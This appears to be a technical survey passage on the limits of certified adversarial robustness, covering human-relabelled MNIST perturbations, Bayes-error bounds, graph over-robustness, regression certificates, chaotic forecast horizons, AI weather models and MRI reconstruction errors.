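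The experiment started with 100 random MNIST test digits. For each digit, a program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other classes, found the closest match, and used it to alter the digit by the full radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on the same new label.

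| Alteration | ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | ℓ∞ radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| By program | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

The labellers were reliable on ordinary digits. They all agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% of them agreed on the other two.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% at a radius of 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the program's images. It agreed with the people on 60% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results section. The 63% figure fits better with the 37% of images that people relabelled. On the hand-made images, the network agreed with people 12% of the time, about what random guessing among ten digits would give.

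The proof was correct. But if 88% of digits have a version within the certified radius that people would relabel, a model that always matched people's labels could be certified on at most about 12% of digits. A certified accuracy of 87% therefore implies that, for roughly three-quarters of all digits, the certificate covers an image that people would label differently. The 88% comes from only 50 images, but its standard error of about five points is far too small to change the conclusion.

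The smaller radius of 0.3 is still a standard benchmark, which Melis and colleagues used in 2026. At this radius, people changed their label on 21% to 26% of images, so a model that always agreed with them could be certified on at most 74% to 79% of digits, give or take several points. The true limit may be lower, because a better search could find more label changes. Jovanović and colleagues' IBP-trained network was certified on 86.8% of digits at the same radius.

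These percentages don't measure how often such images occur in practice, but the certificate covers them all the same.

Robust training made the errors more common. On the images that people relabelled at a radius of 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 51% of the time and an adversarially trained one 16%. At 0.3 the figures were 33% and 0%. These comparisons rest on a few dozen images, and robust training isn't the only cause, since the ordinary network also disagreed with people on most of the images at 0.3. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks at increasing radii, agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

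The MNIST test set doesn't reveal any of this. Its digits are centred, straightened and cleaned up, so shapes halfway between a 3 and an 8 hardly ever occur. A model can therefore rely on features that predict the label only within MNIST. For example, the number of bright pixels is fairly good at picking out MNIST's 8s, even after changes of 0.4, but it is little help in deciding whether a new shape is an 8.

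### Why no simple norm matches the labels

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the way norms measure distance. They call a distance "aligned" with the correct labels if every input of x's class is closer to x than any input of another class is. The usual norms are badly misaligned. In one of their examples, pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch changes the photograph by an ℓ2 distance of 19, and so does adding random noise that leaves the bird plainly visible.

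Suppose the nearest input of another class lies at distance ε* from x, and some input of x's own class lies further away. Because the distance is misaligned with the classes, no single robustness radius guarantees that a model labels both inputs correctly. The model must mislabel the nearer input if it is robust beyond ε*, and may still mislabel the farther one if it is robust only up to ε*.

Building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the original classification task. With such a distance, a program could classify any input perfectly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the class of the closest example.

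This argument shows that a norm cannot describe every harmless change. It doesn't show that small radii are unsafe, because a certificate at radius r requires only that the label stay constant within r, a much weaker condition than alignment.

### Later tests

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) repeated the MNIST test with a small convolutional network and the hand-made images published by Tramèr and colleagues. The network's labels matched human labels on 80.0% of the images after ordinary training and on 57.9% after adversarial training at 0.3. Its clean accuracy fell much less, from 99.9% to 96.2%.

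Rauter and colleagues also found that the program's new labels were unreliable. The program labels a digit altered towards a 3 as a 3. When they retrained the ordinary network on 500 such images with the program's labels, its clean accuracy fell to 7.9%, but with labels from ten people it stayed at 95.0%. Testing for label changes therefore still requires human judges.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on photographs. Its strongest CIFAR-10 network withstood AutoAttack at 8/255 on 73.71% of test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images the network got wrong. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the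 people chose the same wrong class as the network, and the rest showed no clear object.

If people had labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the level at which the researchers' scaling laws predict adversarial training will stop improving. But three labellers from one team are a weak basis for estimating human accuracy, and they also made mistakes on the clean versions of the same photographs.

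The 727 invalid images make up about 7% of the test set, so a model that always agreed with people could still be robust on up to 93% of images at 8/255. The best certified accuracy at this radius is about 42%, so these label changes would explain only a small part of the gap between 42% and 100%. The attack was designed to fool a network, though, and a search for images that fool people might find more invalid images.

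### Do overlapping classes limit certified accuracy?

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue for a much lower limit. Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach when some inputs have no certain label. If a blurred photograph shows a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, even the best answer is wrong 30% of the time. Averaged over all inputs x,

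Bayes error = average of [1 − max over labels k of p(k | x)].

According to Zhang and Sun, requiring robustness spreads each input's label over its ball, so the model has to fit blurred data in which the label probabilities at each point are averages over the surrounding ball. They prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. Their upper limit on certified accuracy is 100% minus the share of inputs within ε of a point where the most likely blurred label changes, minus the blurred Bayes error of the remaining inputs. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this limit is 67.49%, compared with the 62.84% that certified training had reached by 2023.

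The idea works well when classes overlap and their distribution is known. On Moons, an artificial two-dimensional dataset, Zhang and Sun calculate a limit of 85.72% at a radius of 0.15, and certified training reached 84.24%. The CIFAR-10 figure depends on several weaker steps.

An input counts as certified only if every point in its ball gets the right label. Zhang and Sun's proof starts from an objective that enforces this by rounding any partial success down to zero. It then treats the objective as an ordinary average, but the rounding makes that step invalid.

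For the stripes, blurring alone produces a Bayes error of r/(2w), which would allow 95% accuracy at r = 0.1w, although the true maximum is 80%. Counting the inputs near each edge as errors corrects this, and the full formula gives 1 − 2r/w, which is exact up to r = w/4. Beyond that radius the formula is too low because it assumes that the best model predicts the most likely blurred label everywhere, and a model with fewer boundaries can do better. At r = 0.4w, the formula gives a limit of 20%, but the constant model reaches 50%. So 67.49% would not be a proven limit even if the distribution of CIFAR-10 images were known exactly.

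**Estimating densities in 3,072 dimensions.** Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each known image and adds the bumps together. For smooth densities, the squared error of such an estimate typically shrinks like n^(−4/(d+4)) with n images in d dimensions. With the 5,000 training images in each CIFAR-10 class and d = 3,072, this factor is 0.99, so the error has barely shrunk. Photographs fill only a small part of the space, so the error may shrink faster than this.

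The width of the bumps also affects how much the classes appear to overlap. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by 54 brightness steps in at least one value, and balls of radius 2/255 around two images can meet only if the images differ by at most four steps in every value. Any overlap at this radius must therefore come from the bumps. The limit would be near 100% with very narrow bumps and far below 67% with very wide ones.

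Under the usual definition of robustness, a model succeeds if it predicts the test label throughout the ball. Zhang and Sun also propose a stricter definition, which requires a correct prediction for every labelled input that could occur in the ball. An input then fails if it has any chance of another label, even one in a million. Under the stricter definition, certified accuracy falls from 84.24% to less than 0.00001% for their Moons network and from 60.12% to 54.26% for their CIFAR-10 network. The 67.49% limit uses the usual definition, so comparing it with published results is fair.

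The record from certified training at 2/255 is 66.04%, just below the limit. The limit is also supposed to hold for the true robust accuracy of any classifier, even if that accuracy hasn't been proved, but attack results are hard to reconcile with this. Bartoldson and colleagues' network withstood AutoAttack on 73.71% of images at 8/255, and any prediction that is robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255. If the limit is right, AutoAttack must have missed a successful attack on more than six of every 100 images, despite searching a radius four times as large. That is possible but seems unlikely.

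A follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), studies a weaker requirement that lets the prediction differ on a small share κ of the ball. Zhang and Sun find that the limit rises as κ grows. In the stripe example at r = 0.2w, allowing errors on 10% of the ball raises the score of the model that follows the stripes from 60% to 68%. The weaker guarantee does not stop an attacker who can find that 10%.

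### The case that the classes are far enough apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reach the opposite conclusion. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest distance they found in each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

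| Collection | Usual ε | 2ε | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is larger than 2ε, so balls of radius ε around images of different classes never touch. The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 training images, which were either very noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet also had a few such images.

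Yang and colleagues use this separation to prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and let the classifier choose the class with the nearest member. An image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Moving the image by less than r changes each distance by less than r. The image is then still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer cannot change.

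If such a classifier exists, the loss of accuracy must come from the way people train networks. Yang and colleagues found support for this in the gap between robustness on training images and on test images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood a ten-step attack with a perturbation radius of 0.031 on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of test images. The network could evidently fit a robust boundary to its training images, but that robustness generalized poorly.

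They then added dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. With TRADES, a robust training method, this raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and cut the gap from 43 points to 26, but with plain adversarial training, robust test accuracy fell slightly. Better training helps, but these gains are small compared with the loss that Yang and colleagues set out to explain.

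The existence proof has the same weakness as Huster and colleagues' construction for the ℓ2 norm, because building its classifier requires knowing where each class lies, including all the images nobody has collected.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any training set size, there is a family of tasks on which every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy, even though each task has a perfectly robust classifier and an accurate classifier is easy to learn. The classes in these tasks don't overlap, and robust accuracy is low because there is too little data, not because of the training method. The theorem does not show that CIFAR-10 is one of these tasks.

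### What would settle the disagreement

Part of the conflict disappears once we distinguish the images in a collection from all the images in a ball. MNIST digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, more than twice the radius of 0.3, so the proof by Yang and colleagues gives a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust on the collected digits at that radius. The same classifier must be wrong on the altered digits that people relabelled. Separation shows that high certified accuracy is achievable on a collection, but it is not evidence that the certificates are correct by human standards.

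Collecting more images could partly settle the dispute about overlap. If classes overlap at 2/255, a large enough collection should contain photographs with different labels within four brightness steps of each other. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair with different labels is 54 steps apart. Yang and colleagues concede that classes may come closer in an unlimited collection, but point out that such pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets. Pairs that rare can hardly explain a loss of 30 percentage points on 10,000 test images.

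Zhang and Sun reply to the separation argument with CIFAR-10H, a set of new human labels for CIFAR-10 images, in which people disagreed about more than a third of the images. But disagreement by a few people does not make the usual label wrong, and Zhang and Sun estimate that the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 without perturbation is only about 5%. Label noise at the image itself also lowers accuracy by the same amount at every radius, while certified accuracy falls steeply as the radius grows. Researchers could measure this fall separately for images with unanimous labels. If it is just as steep there, ambiguous labels are not the main cause.

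Results on unseen inputs are the hardest to interpret, because a shortage of data and a flaw in training can produce the same test score. Bayes error does not depend on the size of the training set, so if extra data improves a model, the model had not reached that limit. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the best result under attack by three points by using more generated images and choosing model sizes better. They estimate that matching human accuracy this way would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading GPUs of the time, so a robust classifier could exist and still be out of reach for present methods.

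A certified accuracy above 67.49% at 2/255 would refute Zhang and Sun's limit, though a higher limit might still exist. The record is less than 1.5 points below their figure. For CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, the evidence so far favours training, data and the difficulty of proof as the main causes of lost accuracy. For MNIST at 0.3 and above, label changes inside the ball have been demonstrated.

### One word that reverses a text

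In text, a radius that counts edited words treats harmless and meaning-changing edits alike. Zhang and Sun give the example of deleting "just" from a spam message, which leaves it spam and should not affect the filter. Deleting "not" is an edit of the same size, but it can reverse a sentence's meaning.

In the word-hiding version of randomised smoothing, a certificate can rule out the correct response. Suppose a 100-word medical report contains the phrase "shows a tumour", and nothing else in the report reveals the finding. Changing "a" to "no" replaces one word and reverses the correct label. If each noisy copy keeps ten random words and hides the rest, 10% of copies show the changed word, and the other 90% are the same for both reports. The share of votes for "tumour" can therefore differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two reports.

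To label both reports correctly, the system would need narrow majorities, such as 55% for "tumour" on one report and 55% against it on the other. But certifying a label against one replaced word takes more than 60% of the votes. If the system certifies its label for either report, it must therefore give the other report the same label, and one of the two labels is wrong. Better training of the base classifier cannot prevent this, because most copies hide the word that distinguishes the reports.

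A developer can look for such cases by asking people to make the smallest edit that changes the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier language research that collected documents edited this way. The size of each edit is an upper limit on the radius that makes sense for that text.

### Over-robust graph models

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) measured the problem in neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph. A node might be a scientific paper, and its edges the citations linking it to other papers. An attacker adds or removes edges, and the radius is the number of changes. Nobody can judge by eye whether a node's correct class has changed, so Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs from known probabilities, which let them calculate the most likely class exactly.

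In these graphs, each node belongs to one of two equally common classes. It links to any given node of its own class with probability 0.63% and to any given node of the other class with probability 0.15%, so an edge to a class A node multiplies the odds that the node is in class A by about 4.2, and an edge to a class B node divides them by the same factor. A node with three class A neighbours and one class B neighbour has odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of A, ignoring its other features. Two more edges to class B nodes make the odds even, and a third makes B the more likely class.

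Most nodes have few edges, so small attacks often change the correct answer. The table shows the share of nodes whose most likely class changed after Gosch and colleagues added edges from them to nodes of the other class. A node's features are numbers that also carry information about its class. K is the distance between the two classes' average features, in standard deviations.

| Edges added | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
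|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 73.0% | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |

At K = 1, if a certificate against three added edges covered every node that the model correctly assigns to the most likely class, it would be wrong somewhere in the ball for at least 47% of them. At K = 5, the features alone identify the class 99.3% of the time, and the same certificate would be much safer.

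Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust at a node if it first predicts the correct class and then keeps that prediction after a change that alters the correct class. All the graph networks they tested were over-robust. They tested a graph convolutional network (GCN), which combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, using a weak attack that could change as many edges as the node had. At K = 0.5, 30.3% of the GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. The share was 11.4% under Nettack, a stronger attack.

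A model that ignores edges gets the highest possible robustness score against changes to edges, just as the constant model does on the stripes. Gosch and colleagues also prove that accuracy and robustness no longer conflict for a newly added node if the definition of robustness penalises a model both for changing its answer when the most likely class stays the same and for keeping its answer when that class changes. The classifier that always picks the most likely class then has the best possible accuracy and makes neither error. Similarly, the model that follows the stripes is perfect under this definition at every radius. Using the definition requires knowing the correct answer throughout the ball, which is possible in an artificial graph but rarely outside one.

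On Cora-ML, a real citation network, Gosch and colleagues could not calculate the correct class after each change. But they found that for papers with a single link, a GCN's prediction typically stayed the same after more than ten edge changes. A paper that gains ten links to another field may well belong in that field, so they suspect that much of this robustness is also unwanted.

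## When the modelled system amplifies small input changes

Regression models predict a number, such as a patient's age or tomorrow's wind speed, instead of a label. The correct number usually changes a little whenever the input does, so a useful certificate limits how much the output can change rather than requiring it to stay the same.

A model f has a regression certificate at an input x, with radius r and tolerance τ (tau), if

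|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ τ for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

The earlier methods also give valid values of τ. Near the input (1, 0), the score of the two-unit network equals 2x₁ − 1. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3, the score ranges from 0.4 to 1.6, so the smallest valid τ is 0.6. IBP bounds the score between −0.2 and 2.2, which proves only τ = 1.2. If a single-output network has Lipschitz constant L, then τ = L·r is valid at every input.

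### Certifying a smoothed prediction

Randomised smoothing works for regression if the system averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input instead of taking a vote. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) certifies this average, g(x). Earlier methods guaranteed that the smoothed output stays close to the base model's output, although users deploy the smoothed model.

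The simplest of the new certificates uses C, the variance of the base model's output over the noisy copies. Moving the input by δ changes how much each noisy point counts towards the average. The new weight is the ratio of the two noise densities at that point, and this ratio has a variance of e^(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average can change by at most the product of the two standard deviations:

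|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ √C · √(e^(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1).

Setting the right-hand side equal to τ gives the certified radius r = σ√(ln(1 + τ²/C)).

Variance alone cannot distinguish a steady slope from erratic behaviour. Zhang and Frank therefore also estimate G, the length of the gradient of g, which gives a tighter limit:

largest change within r = rG + √(C − σ²G²) · √(e^(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²).

The first term is the change due to the slope, and the second covers the variance that the slope doesn't explain. For a linear model with slope 2 and σ = 0.5, the slope explains all the variance, so the second term is zero. With τ = 1, the certified radius is 0.5, which is exact, whereas the variance formula gives 0.42.

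A further version adds the average output and known limits on the output, such as 0 to 116 for age. The table shows mean certified ℓ2 radii over 100 images per task, with each method at its best noise level. α-smoothing, the earlier method, discards extreme outputs before averaging.

| Task and tolerance | α-smoothing | Mean, variance and limits | The same with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of a digit, 10° | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.210 |
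| Age from a photograph, 6 years | 0.817 | 1.651 | 2.152 |

α-smoothing certified no radius at all for 6 of the digits and 59 of the faces.

The new certificates are still loose. In a test on digits at σ = 0.5, an attack moved the output beyond the tolerance for 82 of 100 images, with perturbations averaging 3.4 times the certified radius. For two images it succeeded inside the certified radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error, and two failures in 100 are within the stated risk. But their confidence limits are exact only for infinitely many noisy copies, so the stated risk is approximate. The limits Cohen and colleagues use for classification don't rely on this approximation.

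### A limit that no training method removes

Let y(x) be the correct output. Suppose two inputs x and x′ lie within r of each other, but their correct outputs differ by Δ. By the triangle inequality,

Δ ≤ |y(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − y(x′)|.

If the model has a certificate at x, the middle term is at most τ. The two errors therefore add up to at least Δ − τ, and the larger one is at least (Δ − τ)/2.

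For example, suppose the correct outputs are 20 and 30, and τ = 2. The model must be wrong by at least 4 on one of the inputs. It could return 24 and 26, with an error of 4 on each, or 20 and 22, with errors of 0 and 8. The certificate is true in both cases, because the outputs differ by only 2.

The proof makes no assumptions about the architecture, the loss or the amount of data, so the limit applies to every training method. A developer who tunes a model until it passes this certificate will end up with one that is wrong on at least one of the inputs. The same happens in classification when the correct label changes inside the ball.

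One of the two inputs has to be the certified one. The outputs for two other inputs on opposite sides of its ball may differ by up to 2τ, which lowers the minimum error to (Δ − 2τ)/2.

Developers can use the limit before training a model. If the recorded outputs of any two examples in the data are correct and the examples lie within r of each other, they give a minimum error for every model that meets the certificate.

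### Molecules on an activity cliff

In chemistry, an activity cliff is a pair of very similar molecules with very different potency. Replacing one hydrogen atom with a methyl group (one carbon and three hydrogens) can change potency this much, for instance if the larger group does not fit into the protein the drug is meant to block.

Potency models usually predict the logarithm of potency, so a hundredfold difference means Δ = 2. Suppose a model is certified to change its prediction by at most 0.5 when one small group changes. If two molecules differ by such a change and a hundredfold in potency, the model must be wrong by at least 0.75 on one of them, which is a factor of 5.6 in potency. People looking for better drugs hope to find small changes that greatly improve potency, so such a certificate would be a poor goal for them.

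Whether two molecules count as close depends on how distance is defined. Two molecules that differ by one chemical group may differ much more in shape or electric charge, and a distance based on those properties could make the cliff less steep. An apparent cliff can also come from a faulty measurement, so it makes sense to repeat both measurements before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Chaotic systems and the forecast horizon

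In a chaotic system, small differences keep growing until they are as large as the system allows. While a difference d is still small, it grows roughly as

d(t) ≈ d(0) · e^(λt),

where λ (lambda) is the Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate.

The logistic map is a standard example. It turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x), then repeats the step with the result. Write x as sin²θ. The next value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so every step doubles the angle θ, and it doubles any small difference in θ as well. Differences in x therefore double per step on average, which makes λ = ln 2, or about 0.69. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, a difference of 10⁻⁶ grows to order 1 in about 20 steps:

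| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.300001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 18 | 0.106 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

Suppose a model predicts the value 20 steps ahead and has a certificate at 0.3 with r = 10⁻⁶ and τ = 0.1. Its prediction for one of these two starting values must be wrong by at least (0.909 − 0.1)/2, or about 0.40.

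The same reasoning gives a forecast horizon. Let E be the largest error that the user can accept. The limit allows errors this small only while Δ ≤ τ + 2E. Substituting Δ ≈ r·e^(λt) and solving for t gives

t ≤ (1/λ) · ln((τ + 2E)/r).

Beyond this time, no model can have both the certificate and the required accuracy at every starting value. The formula holds only if τ + 2E is well below the largest difference the system can produce. For the logistic map with τ = 0.1 and E = 0.05, the horizons are:

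| Radius r | Horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 7.6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 17.6 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 27.6 |
| 10⁻¹² | 37.5 |

Shrinking the radius a thousandfold buys only ten more steps, and doubling τ + 2E buys one.

A model without the certificate could in principle forecast further ahead if it received the exact starting value. But if two starting values produce the same measurement, the model receives the same input for both and must give the same output. The limit then applies with τ = 0, so the model is wrong by at least Δ/2 on one of them, with or without a certificate.

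### How AI weather models treat tiny errors

The atmosphere is even harder to predict than the logistic map, because the smallest errors grow fastest. Tiny differences grow quickly in storm clouds, then spread to larger weather systems. Each improvement in the starting data therefore extends the forecast by less than the last, and forecasts have a finite limit even with almost perfect data. Researchers call this the butterfly effect.

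In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested whether a neural network reproduces this effect. They ran groups of five slightly different forecasts with Pangu-Weather, a network trained on 39 years of weather records, and with ICON, a conventional model that solves physical equations. They measured how the wind variance within each group grew over three days.

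When the starting differences were as large as today's real uncertainty, Pangu-Weather and ICON roughly agreed, and Pangu-Weather's final variance was 1.9 times lower. When the differences were a thousandth of that size, Pangu-Weather's variance grew only 3.1-fold and ended five orders of magnitude below ICON's, which means its differences in wind speed were about 300 times too small. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this problem, because the two models had almost the same three-day wind errors.

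*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) is a larger study of six AI models, none of which reproduced the butterfly effect consistently. In ICON, cutting the starting uncertainty to about 10% of today's level extended the forecast limit logarithmically, as in the horizon formula. Further cuts added less and less time, and the limit levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger network, the limit kept growing at the same rate down to 0.1%, as if the weather could be predicted indefinitely far ahead given a precise enough starting state.

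Some of the other models did show fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise instead of storms. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the models on a CPU instead of a GPU.

Both studies use a single starting date, 26 June 2021. But in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same slow growth in networks they trained on a simpler climate simulator, so the effect is not specific to that date.

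### Why a smoother model can forecast better

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing growth to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on Lorenz 96, an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same architecture and loss, varying only which variables the data included and the time between records.

The networks trained on complete data reproduced the true Lyapunov exponents fairly well. A network trained only on widely spaced records of the slow variables was smoother, and its exponent for those variables was about one eighth of the true value. Yet its forecasts of the slow variables had about one seventh the error of those from the network trained on complete data, probably because a network that amplifies small input changes realistically also amplifies its own small errors. The triangle-inequality limit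 still applies to the smoother network, so it must fail on some pairs of nearly identical states, but its average error can be lower.

Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its four networks use time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shrinks from 24 hours to one, error growth becomes more realistic, but useful forecasts shorten from 9.3 to 2.0 days. This evidence is weaker than the Lorenz 96 result because the one-hour network runs 24 times per forecast day and adds new errors each time.

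Selz and Craig offer a related explanation. The weather records used for training differ from the real atmosphere by as much as today's uncertainty about its state, so they contain no examples of how an error a thousandth of that size would grow. A network that minimises its average error should then predict the average of all outcomes that fit the imperfect record, and this average changes little when the input changes slightly.

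Hassanzadeh and colleagues doubt that averaging is the main cause, because networks trained with the same loss on complete Lorenz 96 data do show fast growth. But complete data determine the outcome, so there is nothing to average over, and the experiment fits both explanations. Their better evidence is that generative models, which sample possible outcomes instead of predicting an average, also don't show fast growth.

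Smoothness affects the forecasts themselves. In the 2026 comparison by Selz and Craig, FourCastNet had too little wind energy in features 2,000 km across, and most other AI models had too little at scales somewhere between 1,000 and 500 km. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) cite evaluations in which overly smooth forecasts placed weather systems correctly but tended to underestimate extreme wind and rain.

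A model that damps small input differences can also make an ensemble overconfident. An ensemble is a set of forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty, and damping the differences between them makes that spread too small. Chen and colleagues cite a test of three ways to perturb Pangu-Weather's starting state, all of which underestimated the uncertainty.

Newer weather models generate their own ensembles, and Chen and colleagues compared four of them with a conventional ensemble. At scales of thousands of kilometres, the spread grew realistically in all four. At about 400 km, NeuralGCM's ensemble started with less than a tenth of the conventional ensemble's variance and never caught up. The other three started with about as much variance as the conventional ensemble, whose variance was already at its maximum at that scale, so the test could not show whether they would amplify smaller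 errors.

Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the missing butterfly effect harms forecasts that start from today's data. The omission matters more to researchers who use the model to study the atmosphere. A certificate that Pangu-Weather barely reacts to a tiny change could be true, but it would not be evidence that the weather is equally stable.

### Images from incomplete measurements

The same conflict arises in medical imaging. An MRI scan is faster if the scanner records fewer measurements than the image has pixels, but software then has to fill in the rest. Some details barely affect the measurements, so images that differ only in those details can produce almost the same data.

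*The troublesome kernel* (2020), by Gottschling and colleagues, turns this into a theorem about sensitivity. Suppose the measurements of two images x and x′ differ by at most η (eta), and the software reconstructs each image with an error of at most β. By the triangle inequality, the two reconstructions differ by at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2β. The software must therefore amplify a change in the measurements by a factor of at least

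(‖x − x′‖ − 2β)/η.

This is the earlier limit rearranged: it assumes accuracy on both images and derives the sensitivity that this requires.

For example, let x₁ be the brightness of healthy tissue, and let x₂ be 1 if a tumour is present and 0 if not. The scanner records only x₁ + 0.01x₂. With x₁ = 1, it records 1.01 with the tumour and 1.00 without. If software reconstructs both images to within 0.1, its two outputs must differ by at least 0.8, which is 80 times the difference between the recordings. Noise of 0.01 in a recording could then make a tumour appear or disappear. If the software is instead certified to change its output by at most 0.2 when the recording changes by 0.01, its error must be at least 0.4 on one of the two images.

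In experiments, Antun and colleagues found both kinds of failure in real reconstruction networks. Tiny perturbations caused severe artefacts, and some networks failed to show small added structures such as a tumour. Gottschling and colleagues also prove that a method that does too well on one image can wrongly transfer its details to another, producing a realistic but false feature. They show that such failures, where they occur, are not rare, and that standard training may encourage them.

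These false features can be hard to notice. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clinical evaluation of accelerated brain scans with AI reconstruction. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, some of which could be mistaken for disease.

Making the software more stable does not solve the problem. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a method that reacts too little to noise will also add or transfer small false details. The size of these details depends on the feasible set, all the realistic images that could have produced a given measurement. In the tumour example with noise of up to 0.02, a reading of 1.00 could have come from either image. The two images differ by 1, so any method that returns a single image is wrong by at least 0.5 on one of them.

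### Telling the system's sensitivity from the model's

A model may be sensitive because the correct answer changes quickly with the input, or because the model reacts to things that don't matter. More data or better training can reduce only the second kind of sensitivity without making the model less accurate.

If a trusted simulator or new measurements are available, the most direct test is to find two nearby inputs and obtain the correct output for both. An attack is a good way to choose the second input. The triangle inequality also works in the other direction, so the two errors add up to at least the gap between the change in the correct output and the change in the model's output:

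| Change in correct output | Change in model's output | Errors add up to at least | Diagnosis for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | The model is too sensitive |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | The sensitivity matches |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | The model is too smooth |

A matching change does not show that the model is accurate, because both of its outputs could be wrong by the same amount.

This test needs the model's actual outputs because a computed bound can exaggerate the model's sensitivity, as the layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound does for |x| in Huster and colleagues' example. If the bound on the output change is 9 but the strongest attack changes the output by only 6, a tighter verifier may lower the bound without any retraining.

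Rounding error can also look like real sensitivity to input changes. Running the same inputs at higher precision or on another processor often reveals it, as it did with FourCastNet and NeuralGCM. In the 2026 weather study, the rounding noise also stopped growing at small scales at less than a tenth of the level that real differences would reach, and it did not track rainfall.

For incomplete measurements, Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameter of the feasible set, which is the largest distance between any two images in it. The estimate depends on the scanner, the noise and the set of realistic images, but not on the reconstruction software. Any method that produces a single image has a worst-case error of at least half the diameter, so only errors larger than this can clearly be attributed to the software. An estimate based on a limited collection of images may miss the two that differ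 most. It still proves that some error is unavoidable, but it cannot guarantee that false details will stay below a given size.

Without a simulator or a known measurement process, a second model can help. In an earlier study, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting states of GraphCast, another AI weather model, until its forecasts matched what later happened. This cut the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average over 732 starting times. When they gave the same adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in its average error was 21%, on day 4. Much of the adjustment must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

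In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then adjusted the starting state and GraphCast's weights together, accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. The gap between the two models' average improvements narrowed from 64% to 10%, while GraphCast's forecasts improved about as much as before. A change that helps both models is more likely to be a real correction to the starting state. But both models learned from the same weather records, so they may share some faults that this test cannot detect.

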